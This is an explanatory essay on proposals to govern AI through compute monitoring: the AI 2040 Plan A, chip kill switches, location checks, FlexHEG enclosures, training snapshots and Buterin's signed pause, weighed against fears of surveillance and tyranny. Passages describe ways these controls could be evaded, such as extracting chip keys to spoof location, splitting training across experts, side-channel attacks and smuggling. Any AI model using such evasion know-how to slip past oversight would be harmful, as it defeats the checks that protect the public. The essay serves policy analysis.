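Eventually the chips would run cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time. Until that software is ready, they would have cruder kill switches. If the deal collapsed, each country could disable the computing capacity that the other had added under it, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised the plan for accumulating "dry tinder", chips that regulators keep out of the most dangerous research but a government could quickly redirect to it if the rules failed. The kill switches are meant to prevent that, but they would have to work when both governments most want to disable them.

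The two governments would also cap how capable an AI may be, and raise the cap together. In the scenario, they hold the cap in the mid-2030s at the level of the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these AIs, confined to secure data centres, then work on making superintelligence safe. The first superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal. The ban on training new open-weight models supports the cap, since a developer cannot add safeguards to a model that other people already have on their own machines.

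### How long it would last, and how far it would reach

Plan A's supporters do not expect chip inspection to work forever. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving. He writes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, neither country could be sure that the other was not hiding a few supercomputers, and that preventing this entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". He would rather finish the work within a decade or two, so the inspections can stay mild only if researchers solve the safety problem by then.

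One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan was too mild. The reader argued that if researchers remain free to talk, somebody will probably publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading what they know, modeled on American secrecy about radar and nuclear weapons. A member of the project replied that it is "generally bad to restrict speech for the usual reasons", and that the public needs open discussion to judge the risks. But he was open to the harsher version if there were the political will and a way to limit the damage. This may not reassure libertarians much, because it makes researchers' freedom to publish depend partly on a forecast about algorithms.

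Another part of the plan fits badly with the idea of a small regulated industry. The authors expect brilliant AIs to make economies grow by more than 100 per cent in some years. Somebody could use the same technology to make new weapons, so governments would confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, which all parties would monitor heavily. If the world economy doubled every year and all the growth took place in the zones, after four years they would produce fifteen-sixteenths of the world's output. Inspectors would then be monitoring nearly all industry, though still not homes.

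### Spreading power among companies and countries

Alexander's best argument to a libertarian is that leaving AI alone would not keep power dispersed. *AI 2040* predicts that if the race continues and somebody manages to control superintelligence, a tiny group or even one person will command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. It calls instead for dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders.

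Companies would have to publish the research behind their finished models, but not the models themselves, so that anyone with as much compute could build something comparable. Countries that joined the agreement would receive a share of the compute. Alexander contrasts a race between one or two countries, each with about three big laboratories, with a world of three to five countries and ten to fifteen companies whose AIs are roughly equal. The proposal's forecast for 2035 is about ten companies, in three to six countries, with at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

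The US and Chinese governments would set the limits under which these companies compete, and other countries would join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The plan would thus make it harder for one company to dominate, but easier for the two governments, acting together, to dominate all the companies. Someone who fears a corporate monopoly on superintelligence might accept this, but someone who fears an alliance of the two strongest states would not. The requirement to publish research would protect against such an alliance only as long as those states kept enforcing the requirement.

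Alexander acknowledges that a "less-idealistic government" could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out the parts that disperse it. He also expects foreign AI companies to block American users whenever the US government demands it, so Americans could not count on escaping censorship by using a foreign model.

A reader of the launch announcement for *AI 2040* suggested that the government might instead take over the AI companies. The reader cited the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents broad powers over industry, and recalled that the United States had once banned alcohol. In the reader's view, few politicians who believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, and those who did not believe in it would have no reason to make a deal with China. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same authors, includes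 this danger in one of its endings, in which the leading company gradually merges with the most ambitious parts of the state. The objection is a serious one for anyone who describes Plan A as ordinary regulation. Governments are usually content to inspect egg farms because owning them would confer no particular power, whereas owning superintelligence would.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

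Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares Plan A with the rules on potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make these drugs must register with the government and submit to inspection. Pharmacies must do much the same, and also show that thieves cannot easily get at their stock. Most people outside the industry never notice these rules. He argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them and bigger companies own those factories.

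Alexander distinguishes between the direct and indirect harms of a rule. If the government bans cocaine, the direct harm is that people who enjoy the drug cannot get it. Indirect harm occurs when enforcement expands the powers of the state or provokes dangerous forms of evasion. He blames the cocaine ban for no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches, sniffer dogs at airports, Mexican cartels and Colombian paramilitaries.

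He expects the direct cost for chips to be a price increase of perhaps a few per cent. By his figures, the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, so a 5 per cent increase would disappear in about seven weeks. Controlled medicines have also stayed cheap, and a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. He admits that the rules for these medicines cause a great deal of aggravation: doctors fill in forms and argue with pharmacists, patients miss prescriptions, and there are occasional crippling shortages.

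As for the indirect costs, he sees no reason why paperwork for chip factories should threaten freedom when paperwork for other factories does not. He estimates that Plan A would move the AI-chip business from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th, in how annoying its regulation is. A footnote shows how rough this is:

| Who estimated | Percentile now | Percentile under Plan A |
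|---|---|---|
| Alexander, in his main text | about 50th | about 95th |
| Alexander, in the footnote | 40th | 75th |
| A chip expert he consulted | 20th | 95th |
| Claude Fable, an AI model | 60th | 97th |

Everyone in the table expects a large increase, but they disagree about where the industry is on the scale today, and Alexander doesn't explain how the numbers were produced. The scale also measures the wrong thing for this dispute, because it ranks how much trouble regulators cause the companies they regulate. A rule can infuriate Nvidia without affecting anyone's liberty, and a rule that costs Nvidia little can still be dangerous to everyone else.

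Besides the burden on the industry, Alexander concedes two limits on freedom. Governments might have to tax consumer hardware for a while if production grew fast enough, and companies could no longer train new open-weight models. He suspects the second limit may matter little, because the latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may stop giving models away anyway if those of 2030 cost $10 billion. Recent events suggest otherwise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that, within six weeks that summer, a major American laboratory returned to releasing open weights, and Washington debated banning them and declined. A defender of the plan has also written that it would still work acceptably without the ban on new open-weight models, the concession that troubles libertarians most.

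Alexander replies to people who think the whole scheme is premature that nobody expects it to pass immediately. Even in the scenario, politicians take it seriously only in 2028 or 2029, when the danger is plain, and until then he wants only low-risk, reversible preparations. This timetable is more cautious than the one Bostrom suggested and the one in the plan itself, which calls for something similar to be "implemented soon" because it is unclear how much time is left.

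### Where the comparison breaks down

Controlled medicines are a poor example of industrial regulation that leaves the public alone, because the government tracks patients as well as inspecting factories. As Alexander himself says, a pharmacy that sells one of these medicines to a patient must enter the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Patients therefore have a permanent record of their prescriptions for anxiety or attention problems. Plan A has no such record for people who use AI, so its chip rules are gentler than the medicine rules in this respect.

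The products also differ. AI chips run a general-purpose tool for thought and work, and how much of that use an inspector could see depends on technical choices in Plan A, such as where it puts network taps and how much customer data it lets companies keep. The comparison with medicines cannot settle that question, because an inspector at a Xanax plant learns about the drug and has no customer conversations to overhear.

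Drug enforcement weakens the analogy less than it seems to. Police began searching homes and pockets because millions of people wanted drugs, which are small enough to carry in a pocket. Frontier AI currently has a few dozen serious buyers, who need whole buildings to house their chips. As long as this holds, inspectors looking for illegal training have little reason to enter homes. Alexander adds that the ban on open-weight models would not involve searching anyone's computer, because it would apply to the companies that train the models. But drug laws also began with manufacturers and sellers, and the intrusive policing came from attempts to suppress a black market. Kondi's smuggling routes suggest that a black market in chips already exists, although so far its customers appear to be institutions.

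Several of Alexander's readers doubted that regulators could keep the category of "AI chip" narrow. One argued that uranium enrichment is an industrial process that looks nothing like a consumer product, whereas AI chips are optimised versions of things that billions of people own. Others replied that the law often draws arbitrary lines. American food inspectors, for instance, tolerate an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. A critic answered that there is no demand for rodent hair, while a chip designed to fall just under the threshold would immediately become the cheapest legal way to train an AI, and officials would then have to widen the definition.

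The critic can point to US export controls as a precedent. In October 2022, the United States limited the performance of chips sold to China. Nvidia designed the A800 and later the H800 to comply, and in 2023 the government tightened the rules to cover them. This did not lead to the regulation of laptops, but it shows that the definition of "AI chip" changes. One reader who builds home computers from old servers wanted a guarantee that the threshold would rise as hardware improved.

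Drug regulators see a great deal of confidential information, but they generally protect manufacturers' trade secrets. Under Plan A's total research transparency, AI companies would have to make theirs public. A libertarian who cares about property should count this as a large direct loss, even though transparency makes secret abuses of power less likely.

The largest direct effect of Plan A, though, is delay. Alexander defines the direct effect of a rule as people being unable to get the thing it restricts, and Plan A restricts more capable AI. His estimate covers only the price of chips. Elsewhere he takes delay seriously, and argues that the world would still change faster under the plan than most enthusiasts imagine, with a cure for cancer by 2035. That is a good answer if AI is as powerful as he expects. If it is not, he says, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much.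 But the inspectors and kill switches would still be there, so people who think AI is a normal technology have reason to care about them.

### Existing American rules

Alexander argues that critics who now foresee the end of human freedom already tolerate rules very like Plan A's. He does not remember them protesting when, by his account, the Trump administration quietly enacted several such rules in January 2026. As he describes them, the rules require chipmakers to identify their customers as a bank would, and to show that those customers do the same with their own customers. Chipmakers must also certify the physical security of the places where the chips end up, and send chips to an independent laboratory to confirm that they perform no better than reported.

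Their silence is weak evidence that they approve, since Alexander follows chip policy and does not remember hearing about the rules either. He also says the rules were part of a decision to sell certain chips to China. Governments have long attached conditions to exports with military uses, and a libertarian can accept such conditions without agreeing that every large American owner of chips should register and submit to inspection. If he describes the rules correctly, they would show that identifying buyers and testing chips are familiar tasks for officials.

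A better argument from the status quo concerns officials' discretion. Alexander reports that the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it, and allowed it back once the company promised further safeguards. In August, Sexton (2026) wrote in *Check Before Launch* that the vetting of powerful models was still voluntary, that the responsible federal office had a budget of $15 million, and that the result was "ad hoc governance" with the White House making the decisions. Limited government has traditionally meant that officials follow published rules. On that view, a statute that defines inspections might be better than negotiations between a company and whoever is president.

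Congress has not supplied one. In July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, described three other major proposals, none of them law. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It was still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

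### From counting chips to auditing companies

*AI 2040* puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project soon considered the opposite order, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in August with four tentative options for the United States alone, and wrote that the government could begin immediately with almost no preparation.

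The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would reserve most of a company's compute for other purposes, for example 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results it publishes. Outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would check these shares. A third proposal would let a company automate its research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

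Under the last option, independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work was, and the government would enforce a limit. The authors give the example of keeping existential risk below 1 per cent a month, which would compound to about 11 per cent over a year. They consider this the ideal system if officials run it well, but admit that such subjective judgements leave it more exposed to "government malice and/or incompetence". That gives libertarians a reason to prefer the cruder options, since an auditor measuring shares of compute has less room for favouritism than one estimating the probability of human extinction.

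*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) describes the auditing in more detail. Each company would log every job its chips perform and classify it by purpose. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In the paper's example, research that makes AI more capable falls from about two-thirds of a company's compute to a fifth, while serving customers rises to about half.

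The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute really went to forbidden research, the chance that the sample included at least one forbidden project would be about 96 per cent (1 − 0.9^30). Someone would still have to recognise the project as forbidden from the company's own description. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. With further measures, they think auditors could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

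These schemes apply to a handful of companies and need neither foreign inspectors nor a registry of buyers. But they go further than Plan A's chip rules in one respect, because auditors have to understand what a company is doing as well as where its machines are. The logs would include an identifier for each customer's account and a transcript of the exchange, unless the company had agreed not to store that customer's data. Companies already hold much of this information and would publish only totals, but an auditor who wanted to test the classification would have a reason to examine the underlying records.

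The classification is uncertain. A medicine inspector can count pills and compare them with the order book, but an AI auditor would have to decide whether an experiment makes models more capable or only safer, and many experiments do both. Dean and Larsen would cautiously count all the mixed cases as capabilities research, but they acknowledge that they cannot define the term precisely. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would contest borderline cases, and the officials who settled them would be deciding which AI research Americans may do.

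## The view that monitoring is acceptable if technical design limits it

Auditors who check how a company uses its chips may have to see much of its confidential information. Some people who worry about AI would accept such checks only if the equipment showed inspectors almost nothing beyond how the chips are used and could not be used against chosen targets. They don't want to rely on an official's promise, because the next official may not keep it. Engineers have proposed several designs that might satisfy them, each of which requires trust in a different party.

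### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

The simplest design only estimates a chip's location, by timing its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

Cables bend and equipment adds delay, so the true distance is usually much shorter. Cheating with a radio link, which carries signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond instead of fibre's 200, would only raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not on the mainland. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border.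 The chip would have to answer a local server within about one millisecond.

An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem further from the server, but cannot make it seem nearer. A fast reply can therefore confirm that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, since the network may be congested. This would matter if failing the check had automatic consequences, as it would under "region locking", a proposal to disable any chip whose location the server could not verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) includes this proposal among the 20 mechanisms it reviews for monitoring and controlling chips.

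The server can determine only the chip's identity and rough location. The check is reliable only if the secret key has stayed inside the chip, because someone who extracted it could answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in Shanghai. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

Location checks might make trade freer. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the United States would have less reason to restrict chip sales to a third country if it could see that the chips had stayed there. They concede that governments would probably keep several layers of defence, so a libertarian who accepted the checks in exchange for fewer export controls might end up with both the checks and the controls.

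### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

The US Congress may soon require some check of this kind, though to stop chip smuggling to China rather than to prevent an AI catastrophe. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The Act was not law as of early December, but negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, which almost always passes and whose final text was due that month. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates thought chip legislation had become likelier after reports that Nvidia's chief executive had been in a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent.

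The committee's version covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so an American who buys chips and keeps them at home would be unaffected. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and could choose among several, including location signals and periodic visits by auditors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that visits would suit data centres with no internet connection.

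In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" visits give owners time to move smuggled chips, and she wants random or short-notice inspections, as in nuclear agreements. She is right that owners would have an incentive to move the chips, but surprise visits are the kind of inspection libertarians would like least. A location signal makes some of those visits unnecessary.

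A location check can also become a means of control. Shortly before the Act was introduced, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who later co-sponsored it, told Reuters that he was planning a bill to track chips after sale and to stop them from starting up if their owners lacked the proper export licence.

Nvidia objected to this combination. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips do not and should not contain kill switches or back doors. He argued that such a mechanism would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He did not object to optional software that the customer controls.

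The industry also questioned whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. MIT Technology Review reported his account, which Newsroom America relayed in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

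Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that let customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 it began requiring emerging cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from signal delays and from telemetry, the readings that a server sends about its own operation. Nvidia had made an optional tool mandatory for some customers within a year, although Congress had not yet passed the Act.

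Telemetry can also reveal more than a timed reply does. Ansari reports that software trained on readings such as power use and network traffic could recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, though the data centres' owners were not trying to hide anything. A company that receives detailed telemetry may therefore learn roughly what its customers' chips are doing, even if it collects the readings only to locate the chips. The privacy of Fleet Intelligence depends on which readings Nvidia takes and who else can obtain them.

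### Shavit's training snapshots

An inspector who knows where a chip is may not know whether it is training a forbidden model. To help inspectors find out, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 saving snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Later designs have the same goal. According to Ansari, software on the chip would compute each snapshot's hash, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the inspectors trusted. Nobody can recover the weights from a hash, but a developer who later substituted different weights would produce a different hash.

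Inspectors would then choose some chips at random and ask the developer to account for the hashes. To check the developer's records, they could repeat a short stretch of training from one saved copy of the weights and see whether they arrived at the next. Random sampling would keep the work manageable. If a secret project used 5 per cent of a company's chips, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of the project's chips about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^59), whether the company owned ten thousand chips or a million.

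Repeating the training requires access to the weights and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof can establish some facts about a computation without revealing its contents, but Shavit judged this method too inefficient for large training runs. He suggested that the developer and the inspectors agree on a neutral computer cluster and run the checks there. The inspectors would learn whether the records were accurate and the run followed the rules, while the weights and data stayed on the cluster.

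Both sides would have to trust that cluster and the software on the chips. The inspectors would also need a complete list of chips, since they cannot sample chips they do not know about. Shavit left a provably secure and efficient version for later researchers to develop, and Ansari still considers the method immature.

### Enforcing rules inside the chip's casing

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a simpler, secure processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, encrypt results or block forbidden work. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

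The secure processors would issue "receipts" during a training run. Each receipt would record how much computation had gone into an intermediate result, and the sum would give the total for the finished model. A regulator might see only a single statement, such as that the run had stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Receipts could also allow a company that simulates the weather, for example, to prove that its chips had done no AI work in a given month without showing anyone its simulations.

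The device could also test a model for dangerous abilities without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. The developer would encrypt the model, the tester would encrypt the test, and the secure processor would release only a pass or fail result.

FlexHEG could also enforce a rule directly, by blocking any operation that would take a training run over the limit. The owner would then have nothing to report, which improves privacy but takes away some freedom. Someone who thinks a law is unjust, or that it does not apply to their case, can usually break it and argue the point in court. If the chip blocks the operation, its owner has to ask permission first. The same hardware could require an unexpired licence for large computations, or withhold a finished model until the developer had shared it with other governments.

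Most of the safeguards concern who can change the rules. Anyone could inspect the device's design and software. The device would never send information out without the owner's knowledge, and it could run with no internet connection. It would accept new rules only if enough members of an agreed group had signed them, such as five governments out of seven. A high threshold makes abuse harder but lets a few members block a repair that every chip needs, while a low one lets a majority impose its rules on everyone else.

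The designers also worry that regular updates could be used to keep tightening the rules. They suggest that a chip might have to install new software every three months or stop working, which would force owners to accept whatever rules came with it. To let owners refuse new rules, a chip could always return to a permanent basic rule that limits only how many chips may work together. This would protect a university laboratory or a small company fairly well, but it would do little for a large AI company, which could not operate with small clusters.

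Petrie and colleagues discuss government surveillance in an appendix. They point out that the devices would go into data centres, not personal computers, so they would have limited use against ordinary political activity, and that no single government could use them to spy on chips at will. They admit that the technology could "in principle" make mass surveillance and control more efficient, but answer that a determined government could do much the same without it, by allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and ordering those companies to watch their customers. They recommend legal and perhaps constitutional limits on the rules that governments may load onto the chips.

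The point about personal computers is weaker than it looks, because people who use a chatbot on a laptop usually send their words to a data centre, where a FlexHEG device would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. The comparison with licensed cloud companies is better, but it shows only that FlexHEG is no worse than a crude alternative. A government deterred by expense or scandal from ordering companies to watch all their customers might still be tempted to monitor them through a software update.

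Preventing evasion could also make the design less private. The secure processors rely on the parts of a large model exchanging a great deal of data. Some models consist of several smaller networks, called experts, that exchange little data, so a developer could train each one separately and make one large project look like several small ones. Petrie and colleagues think that such splitting harms performance, and that regulators could lower the size limits to compensate. If that were not enough, they say, developers could report basic facts about their training runs and explain what each model is for. Those reports would again give inspectors information about the research.

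According to Ansari, later work on FlexHEG conceded that fully automatic checking on the device is "unlikely to be feasible", partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty. A version in which chips produce receipts and people decide what to do about them is easier to defend.

### A pause that cannot single anyone out

Governments that jointly controlled FlexHEG's rules could still agree to cut off a particular company or country. Vitalik Buterin has proposed a way to prevent that. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), he first recommends making AI users, deployers and developers legally liable for the harm AI does. If he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

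Industrial AI hardware would contain a small trusted chip that let the machine keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not name any device, so the same three would work in every machine. If the bodies authorised their friends' data centres, anyone could copy the signatures and use them to run their opponents' data centres as well. To prevent the bodies from passing signatures to their friends in secret, the chips could demand cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, a shared record that anyone can read.

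This scheme is the most private of the designs because it reveals nothing about anyone's computing. Ordinary laptops would be exempt. The pause would also be severe. If developers kept their current shares of the remaining computing power, a training run that now takes 100 days would take nearly three years after a 90 per cent cut and 27 years after a 99 per cent cut.

The owners of the machines would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the three bodies. Because all three must sign, any one of them could halt most of the world's AI by not signing. A hacked computer or a deadlocked committee might also cause a halt that nobody had decided on. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce this danger, but two bodies could then keep the machines running after the third had concluded that they must stop.

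The all-or-nothing rule also means that the bodies could not punish one developer for cheating without stopping all the honest ones, and they would need another source of information to know when a pause was necessary. The rule protects people mainly from foreign governments, because a state can already shut down a critic's data centre on its own territory by cutting off the electricity or sending the police. Buterin's design would stop a powerful country from using the pause button to blackmail a weaker one, which is a serious concern in any scheme where one or two countries control the world's chips.

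### "Provably beneficial surveillance"

Michael Nielsen has asked whether careful design could limit surveillance in general, including the kind that Bostrom imagined. Other researchers had called for AI systems with a proof of safety. Nielsen thinks this would work only if well-meaning people built all the superintelligent systems, since a bad actor could build one without the proof. He suggests guarantees about the surveillance system instead, because surveillance is "much more naturally a monopoly than is computation". The surveillance system would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now.

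He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees. Some might be mathematical, but others would be practical safeguards, since nobody can prove a theorem about how officials will behave. He is encouraged by how little effort has gone into developing such guarantees. Most surveillance agencies have developed their systems with little outside oversight. They rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives, and they often face no effective competition. He is also surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, considering how much they know. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen.

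That comparison supports his hope only in part. Apple cannot arrest anyone, and the National Security Agency operates in a country with courts, elections and a free press, which may explain its restraint better than the design of its systems does. Harm done in secret is also hard to count. Nielsen cites the messaging app Signal as an example of what happens when an authority genuinely tries to put its users first. But Signal protects its users largely by being unable to read their messages, whereas a system meant to detect plots has to examine some data.

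Nielsen offers a research programme and says it would take extensive work to develop. The chip designs are a small and relatively easy instance of it, because a machine can count the quantities involved in a rule such as a limit on training runs. Enforcing a rule against preparing a catastrophe would require someone to interpret what people are doing.

### What engineers could build now

People who would accept only private forms of verification have to consider what exists. Ansari sorted the mechanisms in his April 2026 review by how close they are to use:

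| Ansari's rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Inspections of data centres, cloud companies' billing records, monitoring of electricity use, export controls |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Software location checks, chip registries, know-your-customer rules for cloud companies |
| Needs research | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, Shavit's training records, FlexHEG, off-switches in hardware |
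| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Training runs that start only after several governments sign, limits within chips on how many can work together |

Some mechanisms have versions at more than one level. Remote shutdown, for instance, needs further research technically, but Ansari considers it speculative politically because many countries would not accept a switch controlled by another country. O'Gara and colleagues did not use such a scale in their 2025 review, which came out of a workshop with hardware security specialists. They thought software updates might be enough for some mechanisms, but listed tamper resistance and protecting owners' privacy among the unsolved problems.

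A treaty between rivals would depend most on the mechanisms in the lower half of the table, because neither side would trust the other's reports. These are also the ones that might let a country check compliance with a rule without seeing much else. Of the designs in this section, only location checks are nearly ready. A government that wanted to verify training runs today would have to send inspectors and collect records from cloud companies, which is the kind of monitoring these designs are supposed to replace.

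Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop counters of this kind, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. Work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. Someone who insists on private hardware might therefore have to choose between going without an agreement for several years and accepting a more intrusive one in the meantime. Even if governments promised to replace the inspectors later, there are reasons to doubt that they would switch to the more private design once they had a working alternative.

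Petrie and colleagues argued in 2024 that this was a reason to start early. They were helping to develop a demonstration unit from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, but did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Starting early also has a drawback for libertarians. O'Gara and colleagues say that research now should give governments and developers tools that they "can choose to use (or not use)" later, but developing the tools makes them easier to misuse. They also suggest that chip companies could use such mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who buy gaming chips and link them together to train AI. That would extend the technology to consumer products and to purposes unrelated to catastrophe.

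### A new point of attack

FlexHEG's secure processor is also a target, because it needs extensive access to the AI chip and an attacker who took it over would have that access too. Petrie and colleagues accept that any extra processor adds ways to attack a system. They would keep the secure processor as simple as possible and publish its design so that outsiders could look for faults. They also expect it to improve security in other respects, since it could encrypt a model's weights whenever they left the enclosure, making them harder for a dishonest employee to steal.

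Another design would scatter perhaps 10,000 tiny off-switches across each chip, so that an attacker could not disable the mechanism by defeating one of them. Each would use about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that the switches would need more, because an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring tiny changes in the power that a circuit uses, and defences against this take up space. FlexHEG can put stronger defences around its single enclosure, but one successful attack on that enclosure would defeat the whole mechanism.

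How much security is enough depends on the attacker. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly look for faults in the software, and existing techniques can stop many of these attempts. A government with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari is more concerned that a government could tamper with the design or the factory to put a back door into every chip in a production run.

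He concludes that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering would cost most owners more than compliance and a government's tampering would leave traces that inspectors could find, as in nuclear verification. This is a sensible standard for catching a country that breaks a treaty, because the other side can still respond when it discovers the evidence. It protects secrets less well, because a company that finds traces of a break-in cannot undo the exposure of its research or its customers' conversations.

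## The view that the monitoring apparatus is the greater danger

Some critics think an authority able to watch and halt the world's AI could do more lasting harm than the AI itself. Tamper-resistant chips would not satisfy them, because they distrust whoever writes the rules for the chips. Some of these critics doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, while others expect it and for that reason don't want governments deciding who may have it. Evidence of rapid AI progress should make the doubters more willing to accept monitoring, but it may make the others more hostile to it.

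### Caplan on how tyrannies end

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist at George Mason University, described the fear behind this view in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that totalitarian governments try to remake human nature and need terror to do it because people do not want to be remade. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, about 65 million of them in Mao's China.

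The major totalitarian regimes did not last long, and Caplan thinks this was largely luck. Hitler fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was most secure when their policies were starving millions. Their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets, and Gorbachev began reforms he could not control. Caplan argues that such leaders moderated mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this from its future leaders by closing its borders, as North Korea has done. But it then stops learning from abroad, and its rivals may eventually grow strong enough to remove it.

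A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. Caplan thinks that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the last century.

Surveillance plays a fairly small part in this argument. Caplan writes that a device like Orwell's telescreen would help a regime root out dissent but "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". After Stalin, the Soviet government kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Caplan sees secret sceptics inside the ruling party as the real threat to such a regime, and he doubts that better surveillance would find them. He worries more about brain scans that could detect disloyal thoughts, genetic tests that could exclude independent-minded people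 from the party, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

Some later writers give surveillance a larger role. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on an effective altruism forum, lists it among the technologies that might let a tyranny last for millennia, because it could prevent people from organising resistance. AI may also have weakened Caplan's distinction between watching people and reading their minds. In 2008 no government could have paid enough staff to search every official's private messages for signs of doubt, but a language model could do this cheaply. If officials confide in chatbots, a government that can read the exchanges has something close to Caplan's brain scan, which a register of chips would not provide.

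### From a common danger to a world government

Caplan thinks a world government would begin democratically rather than through conquest, as countries created agencies for problems too large to handle alone. A global environmental agency with enough power to do its job, for instance, would end up running much of its members' economic policy. He also thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger. He fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the justification for a world government that later turned totalitarian.

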